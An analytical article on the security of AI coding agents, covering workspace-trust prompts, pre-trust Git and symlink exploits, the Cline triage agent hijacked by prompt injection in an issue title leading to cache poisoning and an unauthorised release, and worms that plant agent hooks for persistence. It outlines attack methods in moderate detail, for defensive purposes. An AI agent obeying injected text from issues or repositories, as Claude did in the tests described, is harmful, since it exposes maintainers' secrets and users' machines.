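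Each of Tidetable's three settings (the formatter hook, the rule for the test command and the issue-tracker entry) does more than describe the project. A developer who has cloned Tidetable to fix one bug could ignore all three, run the formatter by hand and approve the test command when prompted. Claude Code already ignores a repository's permission rules, hooks and environment values in one type of cloud session, which Anthropic calls a thread in a project. Tidetable's maintainers rely on the settings every day, so they would lose more by ignoring them, but they also know who wrote them.

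## What a user agrees to when trusting a folder

Several of Anthropic's fixes to project settings held back a command or a credential until the user had answered the trust prompt. These fixes depend heavily on one answer, which the user gives before doing any work in the folder.

### The precedent in VS Code

Microsoft's editor VS Code used to show a separate warning for each known way a project could run code. Microsoft's *Workspace Trust* (2021) gives two examples. The extension for Jupyter notebooks warned users that a notebook's embedded JavaScript could run, and a vulnerability in ESLint, a code style checker, needed its own dialog because ESLint ran as soon as the project loaded. In 2021 Microsoft replaced these warnings with one question about whether to trust the whole folder.

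A vendor that asks a single question, whether the user trusts the folder, can make a new feature depend on the answer without first working out every way a project might abuse that feature. But users will refuse only if they can still do something useful without trusting the folder. VS Code therefore has a Restricted Mode for folders the user doesn't trust. According to Microsoft, VS Code doesn't open a terminal in this mode by default, because a shell can run code from the folder as it starts.

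Coding agents adopted the same idea, but they differ in how much they block until the user trusts the folder. In an untrusted folder, Google's Gemini CLI doesn't connect to tool servers or load custom commands. It also requires approval for every tool call, even if the user has turned on automatic approval everywhere else. IBM's coding agent, Bob, doesn't read AGENTS.md or the project's own rules until the user trusts the folder, according to IBM's *Workspace trust*. Bob's rule is stricter, but it can't protect a user who then asks the agent to follow the README.

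### What a yes turns on

In May 2026 the security company Adversa AI compared the trust prompts of four command-line agents. Its *TrustFall* describes a test repository that contained a tool server and settings that approved it. All four prompts preselected "yes", so the tester only had to press Enter to accept, and all four agents then started the server immediately.

| Agent | Does the prompt mention tool servers? | Does it list them? |
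|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | No | No |

Gemini CLI gives users the most information for deciding whether to trust a folder. It scans the folder before asking, and the items it shows include commands, hooks, skills and tool servers, according to Google's *Trusted Folders*.

Claude Code has a separate approval prompt for a project's tool servers, but the settings in Adversa's repository approved the servers in advance. Anthropic's 2025 fix had only stopped such settings from starting a server before the user trusted the folder.

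Earlier versions of Claude Code warned that the tool-server file could run code, and let the user trust the folder while keeping the servers off. Version 2.1 replaced this with a general question and a statement that Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". Adversa AI gives the new wording little credit for mentioning execution. The word "here" is misleading because a tool server can read any file the user can, including keys and other projects.

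Anthropic declined the report. According to Adversa AI, Anthropic's position is that a user who trusts a folder consents to the project's whole configuration, so the boundary is working as designed when a server starts afterwards. This position is consistent. However, in 2025 Anthropic published an advisory for an earlier trust prompt because the prompt hadn't made clear what the user was allowing by accepting it. By that standard, a prompt's wording can be a flaw even if the program waits for the user's answer.

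*Before the first prompt*, published by Datadog Security Labs on 3 August 2026, examines the short period between a user's decision to trust a folder and their first request. Codex checks hooks more strictly than Claude Code during this period. Since version 0.129.0, it has stored a hash of each hook's definition, a fingerprint that changes if the text does, and it skips the hook until the user has reviewed that exact definition. Hooks from an employer's managed configuration don't need this review. The hash doesn't cover the script that a hook calls, so someone could change the script without triggering another review.

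Datadog Security Labs then looked for ways to run code without a hook in Codex CLI 0.143.0 and Claude Code 2.1.185. In Codex, a tool server listed in the project's configuration started as soon as the researchers trusted the folder, with no second review. Claude Code runs Git, the version-control tool, at startup to collect information about the project. The researchers used an environment variable in the repository's settings to change where Claude Code looks for Git, so it ran a file from the repository instead. Neither method required the model to respond or the user to approve a shell command.

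A list of forbidden variables wouldn't fully solve the second problem, because any program can give its own meaning to an environment variable. Neither test bypassed the trust prompt, since the researchers had already accepted it. The tests show that accepting the prompt is equivalent to running the project's code. Datadog Security Labs advises developers to treat it that way and, if they wouldn't run a project's setup script, to open the project only in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials.

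In a campaign called Contagious Interview, fake recruiters persuaded developers to clone and trust malicious projects, and VS Code then ran a task from the project. Datadog Security Labs cites Microsoft for this account. A job applicant has a strong reason to accept the trust prompt, and rewording the prompt is unlikely to change that.

### How long the answer lasts

Gemini CLI prompts the user once per folder and stores the answer. Claude Code also saves its trust decisions, except in the user's home directory, where trust lasts for only one session.

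A saved answer applies to the folder even if its contents later change. Suppose the developer trusts Tidetable in March, and in May a maintainer merges a contributor's change to the formatter hook. When the developer downloads the update, Claude Code would not ask about the folder again. Codex would ask, because the hook's definition has changed. Cursor likewise asks again after any change to a tool server's entry.

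An agent that saves the user's answer also needs a reliable way to recognise the folder. Corgea's *Trust Dialog Bypass via Git Worktree Spoofing Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* records a flaw, CVE-2026-40068, in which Claude Code used a Git file to identify the project it was in, without checking the file's contents. A repository could therefore pass as a folder the user had already trusted and run its hooks without a prompt. The attacker had to know or guess the path of a trusted folder, but many developers keep projects in predictable places.

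In automated runs, no user is present to decide whether to trust a folder. Claude Code turns off trust verification when it runs non-interactively, and Gemini CLI can't display its trust dialog. Adversa AI found that Anthropic's official GitHub action also enables the project's tool servers automatically, so a server added in a pull request could start with access to the pipeline's secrets. The coding agent CodeBuddy handles one part of this better. According to its *Permission Rules*, if it can't show an approval dialog, it refuses any action that still needs approval.

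### Programs that ran before the question

A trust prompt does not protect the user if part of the repository runs before they answer. Git has caused this problem repeatedly. When agents open a folder, they run Git to find the current branch and any changed files. Git then reads a configuration file in the project's `.git` folder, and that file can name a helper program for Git to start.

Nizry reported in April 2026 that Claude Code ran this kind of Git command before showing its trust prompt, and noted that VS Code and the JetBrains editors once had the same flaw. Microsoft fixed VS Code in 2021 by not running Git until the user trusts the folder.

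On 1 September 2026, Manifold Security published GitSpawn, a set of eight findings in seven agents. The table gives their status on that day, mostly from paddo's *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (2026), a developer's account that quotes Manifold at length.

| Agent | Status |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, at startup | Fixed in 2.1.196 |
| Claude Code, through its cloud review command | Open in 2.1.252 |
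| OpenAI Codex | Fixed in 0.131.0, with three CVE numbers |
| Cursor | Fixed, without an advisory |
| Goose | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
| Qwen Code (Alibaba) | Open in 0.22.3 |
| Grok Build (xAI) | Open in 1.0.13 |
| Hermes Agent | Open in 0.21.0 |

*Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* (Blake, 2026) lists Codex as still vulnerable. This is probably out of date, because Datadog Security Labs had tested a version later than 0.131.0 by the start of August.

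An ordinary clone does not copy Git's local configuration file, so people who clone a malicious repository from GitHub or download updates with Git are safe from GitSpawn. The attacker has to deliver the whole folder, including its `.git` directory, for example as a zip archive or on a shared drive. GitSpawn is therefore a small risk for the developer who clones Tidetable, but a more serious one for a consultant who receives a client's project as an archive.

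The Claude Code flaw shows how hard it is to keep such a gap closed. Anthropic first stopped running the Git command before the trust prompt, and Nizry's flaw was gone by version 2.0.71. Manifold reported the same Git setting again on 26 June 2026, and three weeks later it reported the cloud review command, which Anthropic had added in the meantime. As paddo reads the fixes, Anthropic now removes dangerous settings each time Claude Code calls Git, so its developers must do the same in every new feature that calls Git. paddo tested version 2.1.259 in non-interactive mode and found the startup route closed, but the test didn't include the cloud review command.

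Microsoft's approach of waiting until the user trusts the folder is more robust because it doesn't depend on a complete list of dangerous Git settings. But it isn't sufficient for agents, because an agent in a CI pipeline has no trust prompt to wait for and still needs to strip those settings.

Other flaws of this type do affect people who clone a repository. When Cursor opened a project on Windows, it looked for the Git program in several places, including the project folder itself, and ran any file it found there with the right name. The security company Mindgard reported this on 15 December 2025 and published the details seven months later. The Hacker News (2026) wrote that no patch existed, but according to Cyber Security News, Cursor later told reporters that it had dealt with the problem on 13 July, just before Mindgard published. Cursor had initially ruled the report outside its bug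 bounty programme, saying that customers are responsible for the repositories they open.

Manifold found another flaw in Cursor's command-line agent, which can create a *worktree*, a separate checkout that keeps the agent's changes away from the developer's own files. A new checkout contains no built software, so Cursor ran a setup command that it read from a file in the repository. It ran this command before asking whether the user trusted the folder, and outside the sandbox, even if the user had explicitly turned the sandbox on.

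According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*, Manifold reported the flaw on 20 July 2026, and three days later Cursor released a build that moved the setup step behind the trust prompt. Cursor then closed the report as "informative", meaning without security impact, and published no advisory. It justified this by saying that the user has to open an attacker's repository and that Manifold hadn't demonstrated a bypass of workspace trust.

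Neither reason is convincing. Many developers use the product to open other people's repositories, and an earlier Cursor flaw that also required this received a CVE number and a high severity rating. The second reason fails because Cursor had not yet shown the question, so the attacker had nothing to bypass. The missing advisory matters because people on older builds would have learned from it that they should update. According to Manifold, the setup step still ran outside the sandbox in August.

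### GhostApproval and the limits of consent

In GitSpawn and the worktree flaw, the program ran something too early. Wiz published GhostApproval on 8 July 2026. The dispute over it concerns users who had trusted the folder and, in some products, had also approved the specific edit.

The attack relies on a *symbolic link*, a file that points to another file somewhere else. Wiz's *GhostApproval* describes a repository in which an apparent settings file is a link to a sensitive file in the user's home directory, such as the list of keys that can be used to log in to the machine. When the agent follows the README's instructions to change the settings file, it changes the sensitive file instead, which can give the attacker lasting access. Wiz found versions of this problem in six products.

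| Product | What the user saw | Status on 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | The edit happened first, then an undo button appeared | Fixed |
| Augment | No request for approval | Acknowledged, not fixed |
| Claude Code | A request that named the link and not its target | Rejected as a vulnerability |
| Cursor | A proposed change under the link's name | Fixed |
| Google Antigravity | A request that showed the link's path | Fixed |
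| Windsurf | The edit happened first, then accept and reject buttons appeared | Acknowledged, not fixed |

Anthropic replied that the scenario "falls outside our current threat model", the set of attacks a vendor commits to preventing. The user had confirmed trust in the directory and then approved the edit.

A good argument for this position is that a trusted project can already start programs with the user's full access, so a misleading file name gives its author little new power. Once the user has trusted the folder, an attacker could use a hook instead. If vendors treated every trick inside a trusted folder as a vulnerability, they would be promising a protection that the user had already given up by accepting the trust prompt.

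Wiz responds that consent requires accurate information. In Wiz's test, Claude identified the supposed project file in its reasoning as a configuration file for the user's shell. The approval request showed only the harmless name, so even a user who read it carefully would have approved an action on the wrong file.

Wiz has the better argument about the second prompt. Claude Code asks about individual edits in folders that the user has already trusted, which would be pointless if trusting a folder authorized every edit. The program can also easily work out where a link leads and display the real path. A person who trusts a folder has not obviously agreed to changes outside it. Anthropic's argument fails for Amazon Q, Augment and Windsurf, which wrote to the file before the user had approved anything.

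However, Wiz overstates the support for its view. It writes that a majority of the vendors treated the problem as a vulnerability and fixed it, but only three of the six had.

Claude Code's behaviour is now closer to what Wiz argued for. Current versions follow the link and warn the user before writing to a sensitive file. Anthropic told Wiz that it had shipped this warning in version 2.1.32 on 5 February 2026, nine days before the report, because of an internal review. But Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, as affected, and says the warning appears only in 2.1.173 or later. Perhaps the original warning didn't cover the case Wiz tested.

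A vendor's formal answer doesn't reliably predict what it will change. Anthropic rejected GhostApproval but warns about such links, and Cursor denied that the worktree flaw had any security impact but fixed it within three days. The formal answer matters more for users of old versions, who may never hear of a flaw that a vendor fixes without an advisory.

### Which settings outrank a repository's

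In Claude Code, a repository's settings override the user's general ones. This suits a team, because the project's conventions should usually prevail over one member's habits. But when a user clones a stranger's project, the same rule would let the stranger override the user's general preferences. Exceptions to the rule, which Anthropic sets out for each setting, protect the user.

| What happens to the repository's value | Examples |
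|---|---|
| Claude Code ignores it | A permission mode that lets the agent act without asking the user; labels in the model menu |
| It waits until the user trusts the folder | Rules that allow an action; access to extra folders; sources of plugins; most environment variables |
| It applies immediately | Rules that forbid an action or require a question |
| The strictest value from any file applies | A cap on reasoning effort; a switch that turns off connectors from the user's Claude account |
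| It overrides the user's general value | Model; reply language |

A user who dislikes a value in the last row can override it in the private settings file for that project. For tool servers, Adversa AI recommends a stronger measure, adding a managed settings file to one's own machine that turns off automatic approval. Any developer with administrator rights can do this, and no file in a repository can undo it. The managed file won't protect cloud sessions, which run on another machine.

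If an employer distributes policies through more than one channel, Claude Code by default uses the highest-ranked managed source and ignores most of what the others contain, without showing a warning. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* describes an option, available since version 2.1.242, that combines the sources and generally takes the strictest value for restrictions. An employer can also have Claude Code ignore every permission rule that doesn't come from the managed settings. This prevents a stranger from loosening the rules, but it also prevents a cautious user from adding one.

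### Whether a repository may tighten but not loosen

These exceptions suggest that a repository should be allowed to add restrictions but not remove them. An agent program could apply this rule without knowing who wrote the files.

Permission rules come close to this. According to Anthropic, Claude Code first checks the rules that forbid an action, then those that require asking the user, then those that allow it. A repository can therefore forbid something the user has allowed, but it can't lift the user's own prohibitions. CodeBuddy also gives prohibitions priority, and it doesn't let a repository's permissions bypass its safety checks on commands until the user trusts the folder.

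Once the user trusts the folder, the rule no longer holds in either product, because the repository's own permissions take effect. An attacker who has persuaded someone to trust a folder can then loosen the limits as well. Anthropic applies the rule more strictly to programs that embed Claude Code. An employer can let such a program supply settings that rank below the employer's managed settings, and Anthropic filters the program's settings so that they can "tighten policy but not loosen it". Anthropic could offer a similar filter for repositories, but teams that share permissions through a repository would have to set them up another way.

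Vendors also change their minds about individual settings. A May 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Claude Code settings* says that a repository cannot choose where Claude Code stores the notes it keeps between sessions, because a cloned project could redirect the notes to somewhere sensitive. By June, Claude Code accepted a repository's choice once the user had trusted the folder. The danger remained, but Anthropic now relied on the trust prompt to deal with it.

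Switching off a feature can loosen the limits on an agent if the feature is a safeguard. For instance, some teams use hooks to block changes to production files, so a setting that turns off all hooks removes that protection. A vendor therefore has to classify each setting by its effect, even if its name begins with "disable".

In the hardest cases, the permissions stay the same but what they refer to changes. In Datadog Security Labs' test, Claude Code still ran a program called Git, but the repository had supplied that program. In GhostApproval, the user approved an edit to a named file, but the repository's contents determined which file that name pointed to. A rule about permissions can't catch either change because no permission became wider.

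Tidetable's test command has the same weakness. Even if the developer ignores the project's settings and personally approves the command, a later change to `package.json` can alter what it runs. To keep the approval meaningful, the agent program would have to tie it to the contents the developer reviewed, as Codex does for hook definitions, and ask again when they change. This would soon become unworkable for a test command, because it runs the project's code, which the developer is editing.

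## Cline's issue-triage agent and its release pipeline

No user is present in a CI pipeline to answer a trust prompt, so maintainers must decide in advance what an agent may do there and who may start it. In February 2026 an outsider published an unauthorised release of Cline, a widely used coding agent, probably after hijacking a second agent that the project used to answer bug reports.

Cline is open source, and most people use it as an extension for VS Code or a similar editor. It had passed five million installs by then. The project also publishes a command-line version, the Cline CLI, on npm.

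### How an issue title became part of the prompt

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a job that started Claude whenever someone opened an issue on the project's GitHub page. The agent was supposed to analyse the issue and write a first reply. The job used Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, a ready-made component for running Claude in GitHub's pipelines.

Cline's workflow prompt was a template that described Claude as the first responder for the repository's issues. It had placeholders for the issue's number, title and author, which GitHub filled in before Claude received the prompt. The maintainers had written and reviewed the template, but it showed only a placeholder for the title. The person who opened the issue wrote the title, so each run's prompt included text that the maintainers had not reviewed.

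According to Adnan Khan's *Clinejection*, the agent could run shell commands, read, write and edit files, search the repository, fetch web pages and search the web. Anthropic's action has a setting that lets users without write access to the repository trigger it, and Cline had set it to allow everyone. Anyone with a GitHub account could therefore write part of the agent's prompt.

The maintainers had limited the job in other ways. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the job's GitHub permissions let it read the code and write to issues, but not change the code. The only secret directly exposed was the Anthropic API key used to run Claude. A reviewer who looked at the triage job alone could reasonably have concluded that a hijacked agent would only cost the project some money and post a few embarrassing replies.

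### The cache shared by triage and release

A CI job usually starts on a fresh machine and has to install the project's dependencies, which takes time. GitHub therefore lets jobs store files in a cache for later jobs to restore. *Cache poisoning* means putting altered files in the cache so that another job uses them. The attacker needs control of only one job that can write to the cache. The other job runs the attacker's code even if its workflow file is correct and unchanged, because it treats the cached files as the project's own earlier work.

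On GitHub, jobs that run on a repository's main branch share a cache. Khan points out that any of these jobs can write to the cache, even if the job's workflow file never mentions caching. Reading Cline's triage workflow would therefore not have revealed its connection to the release pipeline.

Cline's nightly release job published a preview version of Cline. It restored its dependencies from the cache and had access to the tokens for publishing to npm, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, an extension registry for other editors. The production release job did not use the cache, but this gave little protection because the nightly tokens could also publish production releases. The two extension marketplaces tie a token to a publisher, and npm ties it to a package. Cline used the same publisher and the same npm package for both kinds of release.

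GitHub does not let a job overwrite an existing cache entry, which had made cache poisoning harder. In November 2025, GitHub began discarding old entries sooner, which Khan says made the attack much easier. Cline added its triage agent a month later, and its repository would have contained no record of GitHub's change.

### From the first report to the unauthorised release

Khan found the flaw in late December and reported it on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting form and by email. Khan sent further messages on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, one of them to Cline's chief executive. The only response was a ticket number. Khan published the flaw on 9 February, and within 30 minutes Cline had removed the vulnerable workflows and begun to replace its credentials. Cline also stopped its publishing jobs from using the cache.

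The next day Khan received an anonymous email whose sender claimed to have working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had replaced all its publishing credentials, compared every release since 21 December with the source code, and found no unauthorised ones. It concluded that users didn't need to do anything. The audit could show that nobody had yet published a malicious release, but not whether someone still held a working token.

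At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, an outsider used an old npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of the Cline CLI. The only change from the previous release was an installation script that also installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent, on the user's machine. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 and deprecated 2.3.0 at 11:30, about eight hours after it appeared.

The security company StepSecurity noticed the release after 14 minutes. Likhith (2026) explains in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* that a user account had published it instead of the project's pipeline, and that it lacked the signed build record that earlier releases carried. Likhith puts the number of downloads at about 4,000. That looks like ordinary traffic, because the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* quotes the security company Socket's figure of around 90,000 downloads in a normal week, or about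 4,300 in eight hours. Automated jobs probably made some of the downloads, and the number of people affected is unknown.

People disagree about how serious the incident was. Cline said it saw no malicious behaviour but had not authorised or intended the installation of OpenClaw (The Hacker News, 2026). GitHub's advisory rates the incident as low severity. Likhith considers OpenClaw dangerous to install secretly because it can run commands and read files and is designed to keep running in the background. Likhith also mentions a critical flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29, but this probably made no difference because the script installed the latest version.

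The low rating fairly describes the damage but reflects little of the access the outsider had. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that the same script could have installed software that steals credentials. The extension's users were potentially in more danger than the CLI's, because there are millions of them and many receive updates automatically. Cline found no unauthorised release of the extension, and it had replaced the two marketplace tokens by 17 February. But if the thief took all three tokens at once, the thief could have published a malicious version of the extension at any time before Cline replaced the marketplace tokens.

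### What is known about the theft of the token

Khan tested the prompt injection on a copy of Cline's repository, with a personal API key. An issue title, worded as an error message, contained an instruction for Claude to install a helper package before continuing. Claude installed it in every test. The package's address appeared to belong to Cline's repository, but the code came from someone else's fork. The package's installation script ran automatically, before Claude could inspect it.

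Khan did not use the attack to obtain Cline's real tokens. The argument that an attacker could obtain them rests on the workflow files, how GitHub's cache works, and Khan's earlier success with the same technique elsewhere. After the unauthorised release, Khan added a note to the written account, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, saying the tests had not involved Cline's own repository.

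The best evidence of a real attack comes from *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026). Bargury searched GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, and recovered a deleted issue. On 28 January, an account with a name resembling that of GitHub's own automation forked Cline's repository. Twelve minutes later, it opened an issue whose title closely followed Khan's tests. The issue was closed within five minutes under the new title "user error", and the account opened and closed several more over the following days.

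Khan had left the test copy public, so anyone watching Khan's activity on GitHub could have found the wording there. Bargury thinks this is how the attacker learned of the flaw. The issue appeared well before Khan's article, so the article cannot have prompted it.

Khan had noticed that Cline's nightly release jobs failed in an unusual way between 31 January and 3 February. The failures matched the traces left by a cache-poisoning tool that Khan had published, and their dates fit Bargury's reconstruction.

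The evidence is strong for the attempt on 28 January but considerably weaker for everything after it. Bargury could not recover the script that the issue would have led Claude to run. No public log shows that Claude ran it or that a token left the release job, and no public evidence connects the account to the release three weeks later. Bargury is nevertheless highly confident in the whole sequence, including that the same person published version 2.3.0.

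Bargury also infers that the attacker was a bug hunter, because the account had earlier probed a test repository where the software company New Relic invited people to look for flaws, and because the altered release did no obvious harm. This is plausible, but publishing an altered package to thousands of strangers goes far beyond ordinary bug hunting.

SafeDep states that the exact method of the theft has not been publicly confirmed. Cline's account says that an attacker could use the route through the cache, then says that a third party used the exposed token. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states as fact that the third party exploited the flaw Khan had found. Willison (2026) likewise writes that Cline was exploited after failing to deal with the report promptly. Snyk and Willison are probably right, given how well the dates fit, but it is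 still an inference that the theft happened through the triage agent.

### Why removing the workflow did not end the danger

After 9 February, a new issue could no longer start the triage agent, but a token stolen earlier would still work until someone revoked it. Cline tried to revoke the npm token on 9 February but deleted the wrong one.

Cline checked npm's organisation-wide token page, which listed no active tokens, but the exposed token did not appear in that view. A more direct test would have been to try the old token and confirm that npm refused it. The anonymous email gave Cline a good reason to run that test a week before the release.

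In its first reply to Khan, Cline said that requiring a maintainer's approval for production releases had helped reduce the exposure. But that approval was a step in Cline's pipeline, and anyone with the npm token could skip the pipeline by publishing straight to the registry. The outsider did this on 17 February.

Snyk and SafeDep report that Cline has since moved its npm publishing to short-lived credentials that GitHub issues to the release job, but Likhith reports that earlier releases already used them. If Likhith is right, Cline no longer needed the stolen token for its releases.

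The slow response probably mattered more than the mistake with the token. The workflow was live for 50 days, and the suspicious issue came 27 days after Khan's first report. If Cline had removed the workflow in the first weeks of January, that issue would not have triggered anything. Cline later told Khan that its response time had been unacceptable.

### Three related cases

In late 2025 the security company Aikido had described the weakness in Cline's setup in other pipelines, which run Gemini CLI, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex or GitHub's AI Inference, and named it PromptPwnd. The Decoder's *AI agents in GitHub and GitLab workflows create new enterprise security risks* explains that the untrusted text was in issues, pull requests and commits. The agents that read it often had permission to run shell commands or change the repository, so one successful injection could leak secrets or alter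 a workflow.

Daelman reports in *PromptPwnd* that at least five Fortune 500 companies were affected, apparently meaning that their pipelines were vulnerable, not that anyone had attacked them. Google's repository for Gemini CLI had the flaw, and Google fixed it within four days. But according to CyberScoop, Daelman thinks the weakness comes from how most AI models work and isn't limited to Gemini. Google's fix couldn't repair workflows that other projects had written themselves, and Khan says Cline's workflow had exactly the configuration that Aikido warned about.

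"Comment and Control", published on 15 April 2026, covers agents from large vendors. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* credits security engineer Aonan Guan with the discovery, helped by Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. They confirmed the attack against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. An outsider put instructions in a pull request title, an issue or a comment, and the agent had access to the repository's API keys and tokens.

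The attack is called "Comment and Control" because it used GitHub both to deliver the instructions and to return the stolen secrets, according to Guan's text in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026). Blocking outgoing traffic, which worked against malicious READMEs, helps less here because an agent that answers issues must be able to reach GitHub, and anyone can read its replies in a public repository. Guan describes the same flow in many other agents on GitHub, so changing these three products would leave most of the problem in place.

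Cline had chosen to let anyone start its agent, but the third case was a flaw in the Claude Code GitHub Action itself, which Cline had used. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes an attack that could compromise repositories using Anthropic's workflow, including Anthropic's own. A bot account opened an issue whose text resembled an error message, and the agent processed it even though the author was a stranger.

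According to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*, the agent could read environment variables containing credentials and write them back into the issue. An attacker could then exchange those credentials for a token with write access to the repository's code, issues and workflows. The action's own repository ran the same vulnerable workflow, so an attacker could have altered the action that thousands of other projects download.

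RyotaK reported the flaw in January, and Anthropic fixed the core bypass within four days. According to The Hacker News (2026), further hardening followed through the spring, version 1.0.94 of the action contains the fixes, and Anthropic rated the problems 7.8 out of 10 for severity. RyotaK notes that attackers had already exploited variants of the misconfigurations before the article appeared on 1 June. Updating the action removes the bypass, but a project that has deliberately allowed all users, as Cline had, must change its own settings.

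### What would have made the triage agent safe

Four safeguards could have applied to Cline's triage job. They act at different points of the attack.

| Safeguard | What it would have done in Cline's case | What a stranger could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the issue's text separately, as data | Perhaps made Claude less likely to obey the title | Try other wording |
| Give the agent read-only tools | Prevented the stranger's code from running | Influence the reply, or draw out secrets the agent can read |
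| Keep cached files out of release jobs | Cut the route from triage to the publishing tokens | Hijack the triage job and take its API key |
| Let only maintainers start the agent | Prevented a new issue from starting it | Wait for a maintainer to run it on the issue |

Snyk recommends the first of these. It compares putting an issue title in a prompt to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. The comparison describes the mistake well, but the remedy for SQL injection doesn't work for prompts because a model has no separate channel for data.

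Cline's template labelled the inserted text as the issue's title, but Claude still followed the instructions in it in all of Khan's tests. Khan used Claude Opus 4.5, and newer models resist more attacks of this kind, so separating inserted text from instructions more clearly may help more today. It is worth doing because it takes almost no effort, but the Cline case gives no reason to rely on it, and Khan's list of fixes does not include it.

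The case most strongly supports restricting the agent's tools. Without a shell, Claude could not have installed the package the attacker needed to run code in the job and alter the cache. Khan advises limiting such an agent to reading files and making the few GitHub calls it needs. Replying to an issue does not normally require running or editing anything.

However, "read-only" is too loose a description of what is safe. In RyotaK's attack, the damage came from reading credentials and posting them in an issue. An agent that can read a secret and also write a public comment, or fetch a web address it chooses, can leak the secret without changing any files. Besides restricting the agent's tools, the maintainers have to keep as few secrets as possible in the job. The key the job needs to call the model is hard to remove, but they can use a separate key with a low spending limit.

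Preventing release jobs from using the cache is also well supported, and Cline adopted this measure on the day of the disclosure. The rule has to apply to the release job because any job on the main branch can write to the cache, whether or not its author intended it. Khan argues that the integrity of a release matters more than a few minutes of build time. The measure does not protect the triage job itself, but it would have protected Cline's users even if every restriction on the agent had failed. Khan also recommends separate publishing identities for nightly and production releases, which would have added protection by making a stolen nightly token useless for production.

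Limiting the trigger to maintainers would have stopped the issue of 28 January from reaching Claude without human involvement. A maintainer who read the title first would have had a fair chance of noticing the instruction to install a package, which was in plain view. But this limit removes much of the benefit of automatic triage, which is that an issue can get a first answer before anyone looks at it. It also relies on the check that enforces it, and RyotaK found a way past Anthropic's check. Even with a maintainer's approval, the stranger's text is no more trustworthy when the agent reads it.

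Cline could therefore have safely let strangers write to its triage agent if the agent had been unable to run code or reach valuable secrets and the release job had used nothing that the triage job could change. Tidetable's `triage.yml` can meet these conditions more easily because its agent only has to label issues. The maintainers could give the model the issue's text and no tools, ask for one label, and have an ordinary script check the answer against a fixed list before applying it. The worst a stranger could then do to the repository is get an issue mislabelled.

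## Worms that plant agent settings in repositories

The outsider who altered the Cline CLI used a stolen token to publish one release. A *worm* automates this kind of attack. It steals credentials from each machine it infects and uses them to copy itself into whatever they can change. In August 2025, malware was using the coding agents on victims' machines to look for secrets. By the following spring, worms were planting settings that made the agents start the malware.

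### From using an agent to configuring it

The August 2025 attack compromised packages of Nx, a software build system. The malware used AI command-line tools that victims had already installed (Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q) to search their machines for secrets, then put what it found in public GitHub repositories. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm* reports that 2,180 GitHub accounts were compromised and 7,200 repositories were exposed.

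Here the untrusted source supplied the user's request. The agents couldn't easily tell, because the request came from a program running under the user's own account. But the malware had to be running already to use the agents. Later attackers wanted *persistence*, a way for malware to restart after it has stopped. Agent settings suit this well because the agent program reads them at every session.

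The security company Socket found an early example, SANDWORM_MODE, in February 2026. *Заражает Claude, Cursor и VS Code через поддельный MCP-сервер* (Antipov, 2026) describes 19 malicious npm packages from two publishers. The worm added a fake tool server to the settings of Claude Desktop, Cursor, VS Code and Windsurf, which got the assistants to read and hand over keys and tokens. Victims installed the worm by mistake because the packages imitated popular libraries and worked like them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Shai-Hulud-Like Worm Targets Developers via npm and AI Tools*.

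Mini Shai-Hulud followed on 29 April 2026, in four npm packages from the business software company SAP. It is named after Shai-Hulud, a 2025 npm worm that, according to Snyk, used each victim's npm token to publish itself in every package the token could change. SafeDep described the SAP packages the day they appeared and the next day reported the same malware in PyTorch Lightning, a Python machine learning library.

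According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, Mini Shai-Hulud first used Claude Code and VS Code settings to persist in May, when it reached TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. SANDWORM_MODE, which Socket had found in February, also changed assistants' settings, but it added a tool server, whereas Mini Shai-Hulud added a hook.

The attackers got into TanStack the same way Khan had shown attackers could get into Cline. According to Akamai, they poisoned a build cache, and eight hours later TanStack's normal release job ran their code. The resulting packages carried valid build records.

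Tenable reports that Mini Shai-Hulud and its successor Miasma searched the developer's home directory for existing agent settings and added a hook that runs at the start of a session. This is worse than a hook in one repository because the user's settings apply in every project, so the hook runs even in a folder with nothing malicious in it. Removing the infected package also leaves the hook in place. Agent programs give these settings more authority than a repository's because only the user is supposed to write them, but malware running as the user can write them too.

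### Miasma

On 3 June 2026 an automated program pushed the same commit to five repositories belonging to one maintainer within 49 seconds. The most popular was a library for displaying tables on web pages. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes how the commit posed as a routine dependency update by GitHub's own automation but updated no dependencies. It added a large program that steals credentials and changed five small files so that each would start the program. The commit message also included an instruction to skip the CI pipeline, which made the push less noticeable.

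SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* counts seven such launchers across the campaign. Five come from that commit, and the ones for Composer and Bundler come from other infected repositories.

| Tool | Launcher | What has to happen before the malware runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Hook | A session starts in a trusted folder |
| Gemini CLI | Hook | A session starts in a trusted folder |
| Cursor | Rules file | The agent follows the written instruction |
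| VS Code | Automatic task | Someone opens a trusted folder |
| npm | Test command | A person, an agent or a CI job runs the tests |
| Composer (for PHP) | Package configuration | Someone installs the dependencies |
| Bundler (for Ruby) | Package configuration | Someone installs the dependencies |

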